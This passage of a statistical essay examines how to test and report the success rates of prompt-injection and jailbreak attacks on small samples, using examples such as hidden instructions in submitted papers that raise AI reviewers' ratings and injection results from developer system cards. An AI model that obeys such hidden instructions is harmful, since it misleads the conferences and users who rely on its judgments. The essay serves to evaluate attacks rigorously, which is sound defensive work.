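and p is below 0.05 if χ² exceeds 3.84. For small counts, we can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that this exact version is too cautious and that a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, performs better. The appendix to *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses mid-p when b + c is below 20.

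Li and colleagues publish only the two rates, which fix b − c at 9. The number of papers on which the two versions disagreed, b + c, could be as low as 9 or as high as 75. The table gives the exact p-value at both limits for this comparison and two others from the same experiment.

| Versions compared | Ratings that rose (of 79) | Fewest possible disagreements | p | Most possible disagreements | p |
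|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repetition or three | 46 and 37 | 9 | 0.004 | 75 | 0.36 |
| Bottom of the paper or top | 72 and 58 | 14 | 0.0001 | 28 | 0.013 |
| Strongest wording or weakest | 79 and 29 | 50 | below 0.0001 | 50 | below 0.0001 |

The results for location and wording are significant however the outcomes are paired. For wording, the published rates determine b and c exactly. The strongest version raised every paper's rating, so no paper's rating can have risen only under the weakest.

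Whether the effect of repetition is significant depends on unpublished pairings. The mid-p version of the test would give a significant result only if the two conditions disagreed on 19 papers or fewer. Li and colleagues describe the effect as visible but not steadily increasing, but the five rates, for one to nine repetitions, all lie between 46.8% and 58.2%, and chance could account for the differences. Their conclusion that one instruction is enough is reasonable, since nothing in the data suggests that repetition helps.

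The rates for seven repetitions are consistent with a total of 73 papers rather than 79. If six reviews are missing, only those 73 papers can be paired with their results in the other conditions.

Comparing two models makes this problem worse, because each model has its own base and only papers in both bases can be paired. At ICLR 2025, GPT-5.4-mini rated every paper below 8, so its base includes all eight of Llama's low-rated papers and 290 others that cannot be paired. Three of the eight rose for Llama. Even if none rose for GPT-5.4-mini, b would be 3, c would be 0, and the exact p would be 0.25.

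Fisher's test on the full bases (3 of 8 against 26 of 298) gives a lower p-value of 0.03, but the drop comes from the 290 papers that Llama rated highly, which may not be as easy to promote as the other eight. The test also treats the two groups as independent, although they share eight papers.

Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise because the difficulty of each case affects both results and cancels out. Bowyer and colleagues point out that it can also make a comparison less precise, if cases that succeed under one condition tend to fail under the other. Balassone and colleagues overlooked this when they wrongly claimed that a paired analysis could only strengthen any significant finding. They had paired results but used Fisher's test because they considered it more conservative. Their main finding was that agents patched a vulnerability in 54.3% of cases but gained entry in 28.3%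 (p = 0.019). If no team had done both, an exact McNemar test comparing each team's patching with its own attack would give a p of 0.07. In fact at least four teams did both, so p is at most 0.043 and the finding remains significant.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired tests in which the models' results were usually positively correlated, as they would expect on a shared benchmark. All the non-Bayesian intervals they tried had poor coverage when there were few questions. They recommend either a Bayesian model of the pairs or the simpler Bayesian method that ignores the pairing, which gives wider intervals but is still reasonable.

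### How many changed outcomes would undo a result

In 2014, Walsh and colleagues proposed the fragility index to measure how much a significant result in a clinical trial with a yes-or-no outcome depends on a few patients. The index is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for the result to lose significance. *Meta-analyses in paediatric surgery are often fragile* describes calculating it by adding events, one at a time, to the group that has fewer of them until the p-value from Fisher's exact test reaches 0.05.

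For Llama's two ICLR rounds, the group with fewer successes is the eight papers from 2025:

| Rises at ICLR 2023 | Rises at ICLR 2025 | Outcomes changed | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.023 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 2 | 0.069 |

The index is therefore 2. Changing papers in the group of ten instead also gives 2, since 9 of 10 against 3 of 8 is still just significant (p = 0.043) and 8 of 10 is not. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell by a similar amount between the same rounds, from 192 of 209 papers to 46 of 178, but more than 100 papers would have to change to make that drop non-significant.

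Researchers have extended the index to non-significant results by counting the changes needed to make them significant. For Llama against GPT-4o-mini, this number is also 2. Two more rises among Llama's eight papers, for a total of five, would have given a p of 0.037 and moved Llama from "no detectable difference" to "significantly more vulnerable".

Critics argue that the fragility index adds nothing to the p-value. *Randomised Controlled Trials* (2022), an editorial with simulations, calls it merely a transformation of the p-value that reflects a trial's effect size and power. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* gives some support. Across 66 trials, the index had a correlation of −0.86 with the p-value and 0.44 with the sample size. A result with p just under 0.05 will have a low index almost by definition, so calling it fragile mostly restates its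 p-value. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* adds that the original proposal lacked the simulations needed to support it.

Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2022), in *Fragility Measures for Typical Cases*, accept that the fragility index and the p-value rest on largely the same idea. They defend the index because its units, such as patients, are easy to understand, and because requiring it to exceed a threshold gives a stricter test with fewer false positives. People misinterpret p-values so often that adding a plainer description has some value.

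Their own objection is that the changed cases can be very unusual. In their example, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls had an event. Changing seven patients' outcomes would make the difference significant, but all seven must come from the 15 controls who had an event, or 1.9% of all patients. They therefore propose a stochastic fragility index, which is the smallest k for which more than half of all possible groups of k patients could reverse the result if their outcomes changed.

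Llama's comparison passes this check. Changing both outcomes in a pair of papers would make the result non-significant for 105 (69%) of the 153 possible pairs among its 18 papers, so the stochastic index is also 2. The fragility comes from the small number of papers rather than a few unusual ones.

I would use the index alongside an interval, not instead of one, to check whether missing or unstable outcomes could change a result. In 42% of the preterm trials, more patients dropped out than the index required, so the missing outcomes could have reversed the result. For AI reviewers, the equivalent is the number of papers whose ratings change on a second run. If two of Llama's 18 outcomes changed in a re-run, the result could lose significance even though no papers had been added.

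### The highest of 108 rates

Li and colleagues' main results contain 108 rates, one for each combination of twelve models, three rounds and three measures. Llama has the highest share of raised ratings in two of the three rounds and the lowest share of shortened weakness lists in all three. It also has the smallest base in every round. Small bases tend to produce extreme rates even when the systems are identical.

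Suppose that twelve models all have a true success rate of 30%, and that a tester measures each one on its own independent cases. The average results would be:

| Cases per model | Highest of the twelve rates (%) | Lowest of the twelve rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57 | 6 |
| 20 | 47 | 14 |
| 100 | 38 | 23 |
| 300 | 34 | 26 |

If equally vulnerable models are each tested on eight cases, the one with the highest measured attack success rate would typically appear about nine times as vulnerable as the one with the lowest. Measured rates would vary in the same way among twelve equally strong attacks, so a paper that reports only its best attack on a few cases will tend to overstate that attack's success rate.

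Unequal bases also make the ranking misleading. If eleven of the twelve models have 200 cases and one has eight, the model with eight will come first or last about 80% of the time, compared with about 17% if the bases were equal. The models at the top and bottom of a ranking will therefore mostly be those with the least data.

Chance alone doesn't explain Llama's high rates, because even the lower confidence limit for its 20 of 20 at NeurIPS 2022 is 83.2%. But ranking first is not further evidence that its rates are high.

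When many significance tests are run, some will probably give false positives. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and comparing each pair on nine combinations of round and measure gives 594 possible comparisons. If no true differences existed, about 30 of these would be significant by chance at a 5% false-positive rate. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons.

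The correction for Llama's fall between the two ICLR rounds depends on which comparisons we count. A tester who had planned to compare Llama's rounds could correct for its three pairs of rounds, which raises p from 0.0065 to 0.02. Anyone who noticed the fall while scanning the results for something striking should correct for all 36 pairs across the twelve models, which raises p to 0.24. GPT-4o-mini's parallel fall supports Llama's under either correction.

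### Fragile rankings on large benchmarks

More data doesn't always settle a ranking. In a position paper from May 2026, Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten public leaderboards for language, vision, speech and other models. None of them measures attacks, but they rank models by a single average, as readers do with attack success rates. Oh compared every pair among the top models on each leaderboard (usually 20 models) and checked the one with the better average in three ways:

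- **Effect size:** the average lead must exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the lead across tasks.
- **Win rate:** the leader must do better on more than 60% of tasks.
- **Breakdown point:** reversing the order must require removing more than 20% of tasks.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of these. The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on a general-knowledge test to 75% on a forecasting benchmark and exceeded half on six of the ten leaderboards. On the general-knowledge test, the share was highest among the top ten models, where claims of being "state of the art" are most common. Using only seven of the test's 57 subjects made little difference.

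The breakdown point is similar to the fragility index, but it is based on removing tasks instead of changing their outcomes. Two of the leaderboards have only eight datasets, so each dataset is 12.5% of the total. A leader fails the check if removing one dataset would reverse the order.

A model that is much better at a few tasks can be reliably better on average and still fail the win-rate check, so a fragile comparison in this sense isn't necessarily due to chance. The rate of fragile comparisons also depends on the thresholds. Oh reports that it stays above 50% on all ten benchmarks under the most lenient individual settings, but this can't be right for the general-knowledge test, where the rate starts at 39%. This error doesn't affect Oh's practical advice, which is to write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all the data show, and to give win rates and effect sizes alongside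 the average.

### When a defence "halves" the success rate

Suppose an attack succeeds on two of eight cases without a defence and one of eight with it. The observed success rate falls by half, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 1, and the 95% Newcombe interval for the change runs from a 48-percentage-point reduction to a 26-point increase.

A defence that does nothing would often appear to halve the attack success rate. If the true rate is 25% with or without the defence, and the tester measures each rate on eight independent cases, the measured rate will fall by half or more in about 30% of studies.

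Small tests also miss defences that work. Power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when a real one exists. The table gives the power of Fisher's test to detect a true halving of the attack success rate, with the same number of independent cases in each condition. The figures for 50 cases or more are approximate.

| Cases in each condition | Power if the rate falls from 50% to 25% (%) | Power if the rate falls from 20% to 10% (%) |
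|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | below 1 |
| 20 | 27 | 7 |
| 50 | 67 | 19 |
| 100 | 95 | 43 |
| 300 | over 99 | 91 |

With eight cases, a tester would miss a defence that cuts the true attack success rate from 50% to 25% about ten times out of eleven. Running the same cases with and without the defence can improve these odds, because McNemar's test then applies. It helps little with only eight cases, because the exact p can fall below 0.05 only if at least six cases change outcome, all in the same direction.

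The statistical significance of a difference between attack success rates can depend heavily on whether the test cases are independent. Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, on 123 prompt-injection cases built from 29 attack scenarios and measured a 23.6% success rate without safety mitigations, which is consistent with 29 successes. If a defence cut the successes to 14, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.02. But if all the cases in a scenario always had the same result, the comparison would be closer to 7 of 29 scenarios against 3 of 29, with a p-value of 0.30.

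When successes are rare, the number of successes matters more than the number of cases. In two large tests of equal size, each success is equally likely to fall in either test if the true rates are the same, so Fisher's test again reduces to testing whether a coin is fair. The smallest exact halving that reaches significance is then from 28 successes to 14. If one test has no successes, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant.

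Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with its safeguards running, no attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, while 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. That 0.3% would be six successes if each model faced about 2,000 attempts, but only one if each faced a few hundred. A single success would be no reason to think that Fable 5 is more vulnerable than the others.

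## Designing and reporting an evaluation with few susceptible cases

### What developers and researchers report now

Tests of language model safety often use few cases. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers often use part of one. They cite studies with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that many studies explain their choice of prompts poorly or not at all.

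Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, for which the 95% interval is 41.7% to 58.3%. They attribute this interval to a uniform prior, but it is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs no prior. A uniform prior would give nearly the same interval, 42.1% to 57.9%. They also note that papers rarely report any uncertainty, and they calculate that even in one paper that does, key results would be inconclusive on public datasets alone.

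Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, are more mixed. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports prompt-injection results for three kinds of work. It gives the number of scenarios, the attempts per scenario, the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table shows results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The counts of successful attempts are reconstructed.

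| Kind of work | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts (%) | Successful attempts (count) | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56 | 45 | 13 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54 | 15 | 1 |
| Browser use | 129 | 10 | 3.70 | 48 | 11 |

The first two percentages are almost the same, but the coding successes came from 13 scenarios and the computer-use successes all came from one. If the 2,800 computer-use attempts were independent, the Wilson interval for their success rate would be 0.3% to 0.9%. The interval for the share of computer-use scenarios an attacker can break is 1.3% to 31.5%.

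Anthropic gives no intervals when discussing these results, though it dismisses one difference as noise because it comes from a single attempt in 2,800. It is less careful when it calls Opus 5 more robust than Claude Sonnet 5 at computer use. With thinking on, attackers broke one of the 14 scenarios for Opus 5 and four for Sonnet 5. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of at least 0.25, whether or not the scenario broken for Opus 5 is among the four broken for Sonnet 5. In the coding test, attackers broke eight scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 without a safeguard and 11 with it, a difference more likely to be due to chance than to a harmful safeguard.

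In an earlier post about its browser agent, Anthropic calculated attack success as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered, so a model that visited fewer of the planted pages had a smaller denominator. Anthropic dealt with this in its newer browser test by selecting environments in which the model always sees the attack. VentureBeat praised the card for the previous model, Opus 4.8, for separating results by type of environment, which it said other developers' cards do not do.

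OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to injected instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on an internal test, but the text doesn't give the number of queries. If 99.79% is a simple proportion, it could mean one failure in 476 queries or 21 in 10,000. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 1.2% with 476 queries and 0.3% with 10,000. The same document gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, so OpenAI could have given them here too.

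Anthropic and OpenAI also use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped build it. Anthropic tested 1,130 attacks from 28 scenarios and reports that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. OpenAI tested 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round, and reports 27.0% for the same model. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% in Anthropic's document with Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's therefore means comparing results from different sets of attacks.

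Small differences on this benchmark deserve caution, even within one document. Anthropic ranks Opus 5 first at 2.0%, ahead of Mythos 5 at 2.6%. If all 28 scenarios have equal weight, each accounts for 3.6 percentage points, so the gap is about a sixth of one scenario. The top two models on Gray Swan's public tracker are similarly close. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 2.3% and 2.5% of attacks succeeded against them within 15 attempts.

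| Result | Cases | Attempts per case | Number of successes | Interval in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three kinds of work | 40, 14 and 129 scenarios | 200, 200 and 10 | Can be worked out | No |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | 1, 10 and 15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, internal injection test | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 attacks | 1, 10 and 15 | No | No |
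| Li and colleagues, main results | Percentage of papers only | 1 | Can be worked out for some models | No |

### Checking a percentage against whole counts

A success rate is one whole number divided by another, so some percentages are impossible for a given number of cases. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers used this fact to check published psychology papers with their GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means). About half of the 71 papers they could check reported at least one average that was impossible for the stated sample size.

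For attack success rates, a percentage P printed to one decimal place is possible on a base of n if some whole number k satisfies

|100k/n − P| ≤ 0.05

The check works best on small bases. There are 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 to one decimal place, and a base of 43 can produce only 44 of them, so a wrong figure would nearly always fail. A base of 298 can produce 299, so a wrong figure would pass about 30% of the time, and with a base of 1,000 every figure would pass.

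Rounding and formatting can make a reported success rate arithmetically impossible. Anthropic's 3.70% for browser use is impossible on 1,290 attempts, because 47 successes would be 3.64% and 48 would be 3.72%. Most likely someone rounded 3.72% to 3.7%, and the table's formatting added a zero.

Rounding may also explain an inconsistency in the side experiment on Gemini-3-Flash by Li and colleagues. Of the 14 settings they tested, 13 have rates that fit a base of 79 papers on all three measures. For the other setting, which repeats the instruction seven times, they report 48.0%, 43.8% and 23.3%, none of which is possible with 79 papers. With 73 papers, 32 successes give 43.8% and 17 give 23.3%, but 35 give 47.945%, which rounds to 47.9%. It becomes 48.0% only if someone rounds it first to 47.95% and then to one decimal place. This is plausible because Li and colleagues give some rates to two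 decimal places in their text.

No base of 79 or fewer papers fits all three figures without this double rounding. An exact 48.0% requires 25, 50 or 75 papers, and none of those can give 43.8%. The base was therefore probably 73, but a reader can't be sure.

Double rounding doesn't help with the main results for two Gemini models at ICLR 2025. The share of papers rated below 8 implies a base of 42 or 43 papers for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 39 or 40 for Gemini-3-Flash.

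| Model | Measure | Published (%) | Nearest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Rating rose | 74.5 | 74.4% (32 of 43) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Promoted to 8 or above | 65.3 | 65.1% (28 of 43) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Fewer weaknesses | 42.2 | 41.9% (18 of 43) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Rating rose | 74.3 | 74.4% (29 of 39) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Promoted to 8 or above | 62.6 | 62.5% (25 of 40) |
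| Gemini-3-Flash | Fewer weaknesses | 41.2 | 41.0% (16 of 39) |

Missing reviews would make the denominators smaller, but no smaller denominator fits all three rates for either model. In the same round, a third model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, passes on all three measures, with 31, 26 and 18 successes among 41 papers.

Readers can also check the combined rates for the three rounds, because each must lie between the lowest and highest rates for the individual rounds. Gemini-3-Flash's ratings rose for 74.2%, 73.3% and 74.3% of low-rated papers in the three rounds, but Li and colleagues give a combined rate of 75.95% in the text. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the share of reviews with fewer weaknesses was 49.8%, 31.3% and 43.9%, but the combined figure is 17.37%. Gemini-2.5-Flash's three combined rates fit a base of 181 papers and no other base up to 262, which is roughly the number the table implies.

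These checks don't show which figures are wrong or how the discrepancies arose. Most of the discrepancies are small, and they don't threaten the conclusion that the Gemini models are easy to manipulate. But because of them, readers can't verify these rates from the paper. The released model outputs should resolve the discrepancies. A column of counts would have let readers check the rates directly.

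### When other fields withhold a percentage

The US National Center for Health Statistics, which runs national health surveys, adopted standards in 2017 for when to publish a proportion. It withholds a proportion if the sample, or the effective sample when responses are clustered, is smaller than 30. It also withholds a proportion if its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. If the sample is large enough and the interval is at most 5 points wide, it publishes the proportion. For widths between these limits, it publishes the proportion only if the interval is no wider than 1.3 times the proportion.

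Applied to the AI-reviewer study, these standards give some strange results:

| Result | Count | Width of interval (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, low-rated papers, ICLR 2025 | 3 of 8 | 67 | Withhold |
| Llama-3.3-70B, low-rated papers, ICLR 2023 | 10 of 10 | 31 | Withhold |
| Llama-3.3-70B, low-rated papers, all three rounds | 33 of 38 | 24 | Publish |
| Llama-3.3-70B, all papers, ICLR 2025 | 3 of 298 | 3 | Publish |
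| GPT-4o-mini, low-rated papers, ICLR 2025 | 46 of 178 | 13 | Publish |

A minimum sample size rewards testers for merging groups that they should keep apart. Under such a rule, a tester would have to withhold a rate of 3/8 but could publish 3/298, although both rates depend on the same three papers. The tester could also publish Llama's combined rate of 86.8%, which hides a sharp fall between rounds.

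Medical journals tend to control how authors present results from small samples instead of withholding them. Under the SAMPL guidelines, which Thomas Lang and Douglas Altman wrote for biomedical journals, authors should report the numerator and denominator of every percentage. *Annals of Internal Medicine* tells authors to leave out decimals if the sample is smaller than 200, so 37.5% of eight patients would become 38%. Rounding removes false precision but makes the count harder to reconstruct, so it is only a good idea if the authors print the count too.

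The best argument for withholding a percentage is that people copy it without its caveats. Llama's 100.0% is the kind of figure that ends up in a headline or a ranking without the warning from the appendix. A government agency has millions of readers, most of whom will never look at an interval.

But withholding these results would remove Llama's ten of ten and its significant contrast with three of eight, and later researchers could not combine them with new data. The models left out of the table would also be the most lenient reviewers, whose behaviour a conference would want to know about.

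When a success rate is based on fewer than about 30 cases, the better compromise is to publish the count and interval without the percentage, and to leave the result out of rankings. A count such as "3 of 8" is hard to mistake for a precise measurement. The cutoff of 30 is only a convention.

### What more susceptible cases would cost

To estimate a rate to within m on either side, a tester needs about

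n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

susceptible cases. The worst case is a true rate of 50%, for which a margin of ten percentage points takes 96 cases. Dividing by the share of papers that are susceptible gives the number of papers to review. The table uses the shares at ICLR 2025.

| Margin of error (points) | Susceptible cases | Papers for GPT-4o-mini (59.7% susceptible) | Papers for Gemini-2.5-Flash (14.3%) | Papers for Llama-3.3-70B (2.7%) |
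|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 | 24 | 40 | 170 | 900 |
| ±15 | 43 | 70 | 300 | 1,600 |
| ±10 | 96 | 160 | 670 | 3,600 |
| ±5 | 384 | 640 | 2,690 | 14,300 |

For Llama, a margin of five points would take more papers than the 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that Huang and Zhou rated.

A tester needs fewer reviews than these numbers imply if they run the clean reviews first and attack only the susceptible papers. Li and colleagues produced 596 Llama reviews for ICLR 2025, but only eight papers were susceptible, so 298 clean reviews and eight attacked ones would have given the same conditional rate. Testing all twelve models on 96 susceptible papers each would take about 8,400 clean reviews and 1,152 attacked ones, or about 9,500 in total, compared with 7,152 in the study. Without Llama, the total would be about 5,800, fewer than the 6,556 reviews the study used for the other eleven models.

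Skipping the highly rated papers means fewer attacks, but the tester then can't count how many of those papers' ratings would fall, which is a useful sign of noise. Attacking a random sample of them, perhaps 100 per model, would give a reasonable estimate.

Extra cases take far more compute in some jailbreak tests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that defeats a model's training, takes 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per prompt with default settings. They accept that academics often lack the resources to run a full dataset, but point out that when each team picks its own small subset, every later team has to re-run the older methods on its own subset for a fair comparison, so the field as a whole uses more compute. They recommend that dataset authors define a standard small subset.

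#### Sampling weaker papers

A tester can also sample papers that are more likely to be susceptible, such as rejected ones. Li and colleagues' ICLR 2025 sample has about 75 rejected papers. In the best case, all eight of Llama's low-rated papers would be among them, so about 11% of rejected papers would be susceptible. A margin of error of ten percentage points would then require about 900 rejected papers instead of 3,600 mixed ones. The actual share may be lower, because an AI reviewer this lenient may not agree with the human decisions.

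Evaluators should select papers using information that doesn't come from the model under test, such as human ratings. Selecting papers that the model itself had rated low would make regression to the mean likely.

Extra weak papers also change which papers the rate represents. To describe the whole conference, the tester has to weight each group by its real share of submissions. Suppose group h makes up a share w_h of submissions, and the tester reviews N_h papers from it, of which S_h are susceptible and k_h rise. The conditional rate for the conference is then

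Σ w_h(k_h/N_h) / Σ w_h(S_h/N_h)

For example, suppose a tester reviews 200 rejected papers, of which 20 are susceptible and eight rise, and 200 accepted papers, of which two are susceptible and both rise. The raw rate is 10 of 22, or 45.5%. If 70% of submissions are rejected, the weighted rate is 0.031/0.073, or 42.5%. The usual interval for 10 of 22 does not apply exactly to the weighted rate, because each rejected paper counts for more than each accepted one.

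#### Collecting until there are enough

The figure of 3,600 papers for Llama is an estimate based on eight cases. The Wilson interval for Llama's susceptible share is 1.4% to 5.2%, so finding 96 susceptible papers could mean testing about 1,800 to 7,000. A tester who fixes the number of papers in advance might end up with far fewer susceptible cases than planned.

Alternatively, a tester can fix the number of susceptible cases and review clean papers until reaching it. If the true share of susceptible cases is s and the target is M, the number of papers needed averages M/s, with a standard deviation of √(M(1 − s))/s. For 96 cases and a share of 2.7%, that is about 3,600 papers, with a standard deviation of about 360. Because the number of papers needed is uncertain, the tester should also set a maximum and report whether the search reached it.

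Stopping this way doesn't bias the attack success rate, because the decision to stop depends only on clean results. The rate would be biased if the tester looked at the attack results while collecting papers and stopped when the rate looked impressive. Estimating the susceptible share as M divided by the number of papers gives a value that is slightly too high on average, because the search always ends on a susceptible paper. Using (M − 1)/(papers − 1) corrects this.

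#### Fixing the threshold first

Testers should settle the definition of "susceptible" before running the attack, because changing it is the easiest way to increase the number of susceptible cases. A tester who tries thresholds of 5, 6 and 8 and reports only the most striking rate leaves readers unaware of the other two comparisons.

The threshold should also match the outcome. Papers rated below 8 are a suitable base for counting promotions to 8, but the natural base for counting any rise in rating is all papers rated below 10. Li and colleagues could calculate the success rate for any rise from their existing outputs. For a lenient model, most of these successes would be moves from 8 to 10, which matter less to a conference than a weak paper reaching 8.

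Another option is to take the lowest-rated quarter of papers for each model, which would give every model about 75 papers at ICLR 2025. But Llama rated 290 of the 298 papers 8 or higher, so most of its quarter would be papers that already had high ratings, chosen at random from many with the same rating.

### Measures that use every paper

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, avoided the problem of a small base by measuring the average change in rating over all their papers. They drew 100 ICLR 2025 submissions at random, published the random seed so others can draw the same sample, and had each AI reviewer rate every paper three times. The table shows the results for one hidden instruction. The last column is the average gain divided by the largest gain possible on a scale that ends at 10.

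| Reviewer | Average without attack | Average with attack | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.86 | 2.80 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 1.91 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.93 | 0.20 | 5 |

The margin of error for an average gain is about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the gains across papers and n is the number of papers. If s were 1.5 points, 298 papers would give a margin of 0.17 points for any reviewer, even one as lenient as Llama.

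The average still depends on how high the reviewer's scores are without an attack. DeepSeek's gain of 2.80 points is nearly the most that any attack could have achieved, so a stronger instruction could increase it only slightly. The average also can't show whether every paper gained a little or a few gained a lot. Zhou and colleagues therefore report that 96% of papers gained at least two points with DeepSeek and 42% gained at least three. A conference that accepts papers above a cutoff needs figures like these more than the average.

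The standard deviation given for DeepSeek's 9.86 is 0.04. This is presumably the variation between the averages of the three runs, because ratings of individual papers would vary much more. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of 100 papers, so it doesn't work as a confidence interval for ICLR submissions in general.

Publishing both averages also lets readers catch mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give GPT-5's largest gain from a fixed instruction as 1.60 points in one passage and 1.24 in another. Their table has averages of 5.73 and 6.97, so 1.24 is right.

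The unconditional rate uses every paper and takes no extra work once the tester has the conditional rate, so reports should give both rates together.

### A reporting checklist

Kaur points out that, before running a test, a laboratory can calculate what the test could prove. The first three items below belong at that stage, and the rest belong in the published results.

1. Define a success, a susceptible case and the threshold between them before running the attack.
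2. Choose the number of susceptible cases from the margin of error that the conclusion needs, and state the rule for stopping.
3. Plan a second clean run of every susceptible case.
4. Explain how the cases were chosen and which larger population they represent. If the sample favours some groups, give the size of each group.
5. Print the successes, the susceptible cases and the total for every rate, including the cases dropped for missing or invalid outputs.
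6. Put a 95% interval beside each rate and name the method. If the base is below about 30, print the count without a percentage.
7. Report the conditional and unconditional rates together.
8. State how many attempts each case received and whether the rate counts attempts or cases. If cases share a template or scenario, give the number of separate scenarios.
9. Give the exact attack and the exact version of the model. Li and colleagues print one wording of their main instruction in the methods and another in a figure caption, and in their own side experiment two similar wordings raised 73.4% and 84.8% of ratings.
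10. Record the software settings. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable settings and measured success rates from 71% to 85%.
11. Release the result for each case, so that others can pair models on the same cases or try another threshold.
12. Put any warning about a small base next to the rate, where people who copy the number will see it.

For Llama-3.3-70B at ICLR 2025, Li and colleagues' main table has "37.5". With reconstructed counts, a fuller statement would be:

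> We had Llama-3.3-70B (version of December 6, 2024) review 298 ICLR 2025 papers, about three-quarters of them accepted, once as submitted and once with a hidden instruction at the top. Without the instruction, it rated eight papers below 8. With the instruction, three of those eight ratings (95% Wilson interval 14% to 69%) rose, all to 8 or above. These three papers are 1.0% of all papers reviewed. We did not repeat the reviews without the instruction, so we do not know how many of the three ratings would have risen anyway. The result applies only to this instruction in this position, and we do not rank Llama against models that rated more papers below 8.

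In a table, "3/8 (14–69%)" would fit in the same cell as "37.5".
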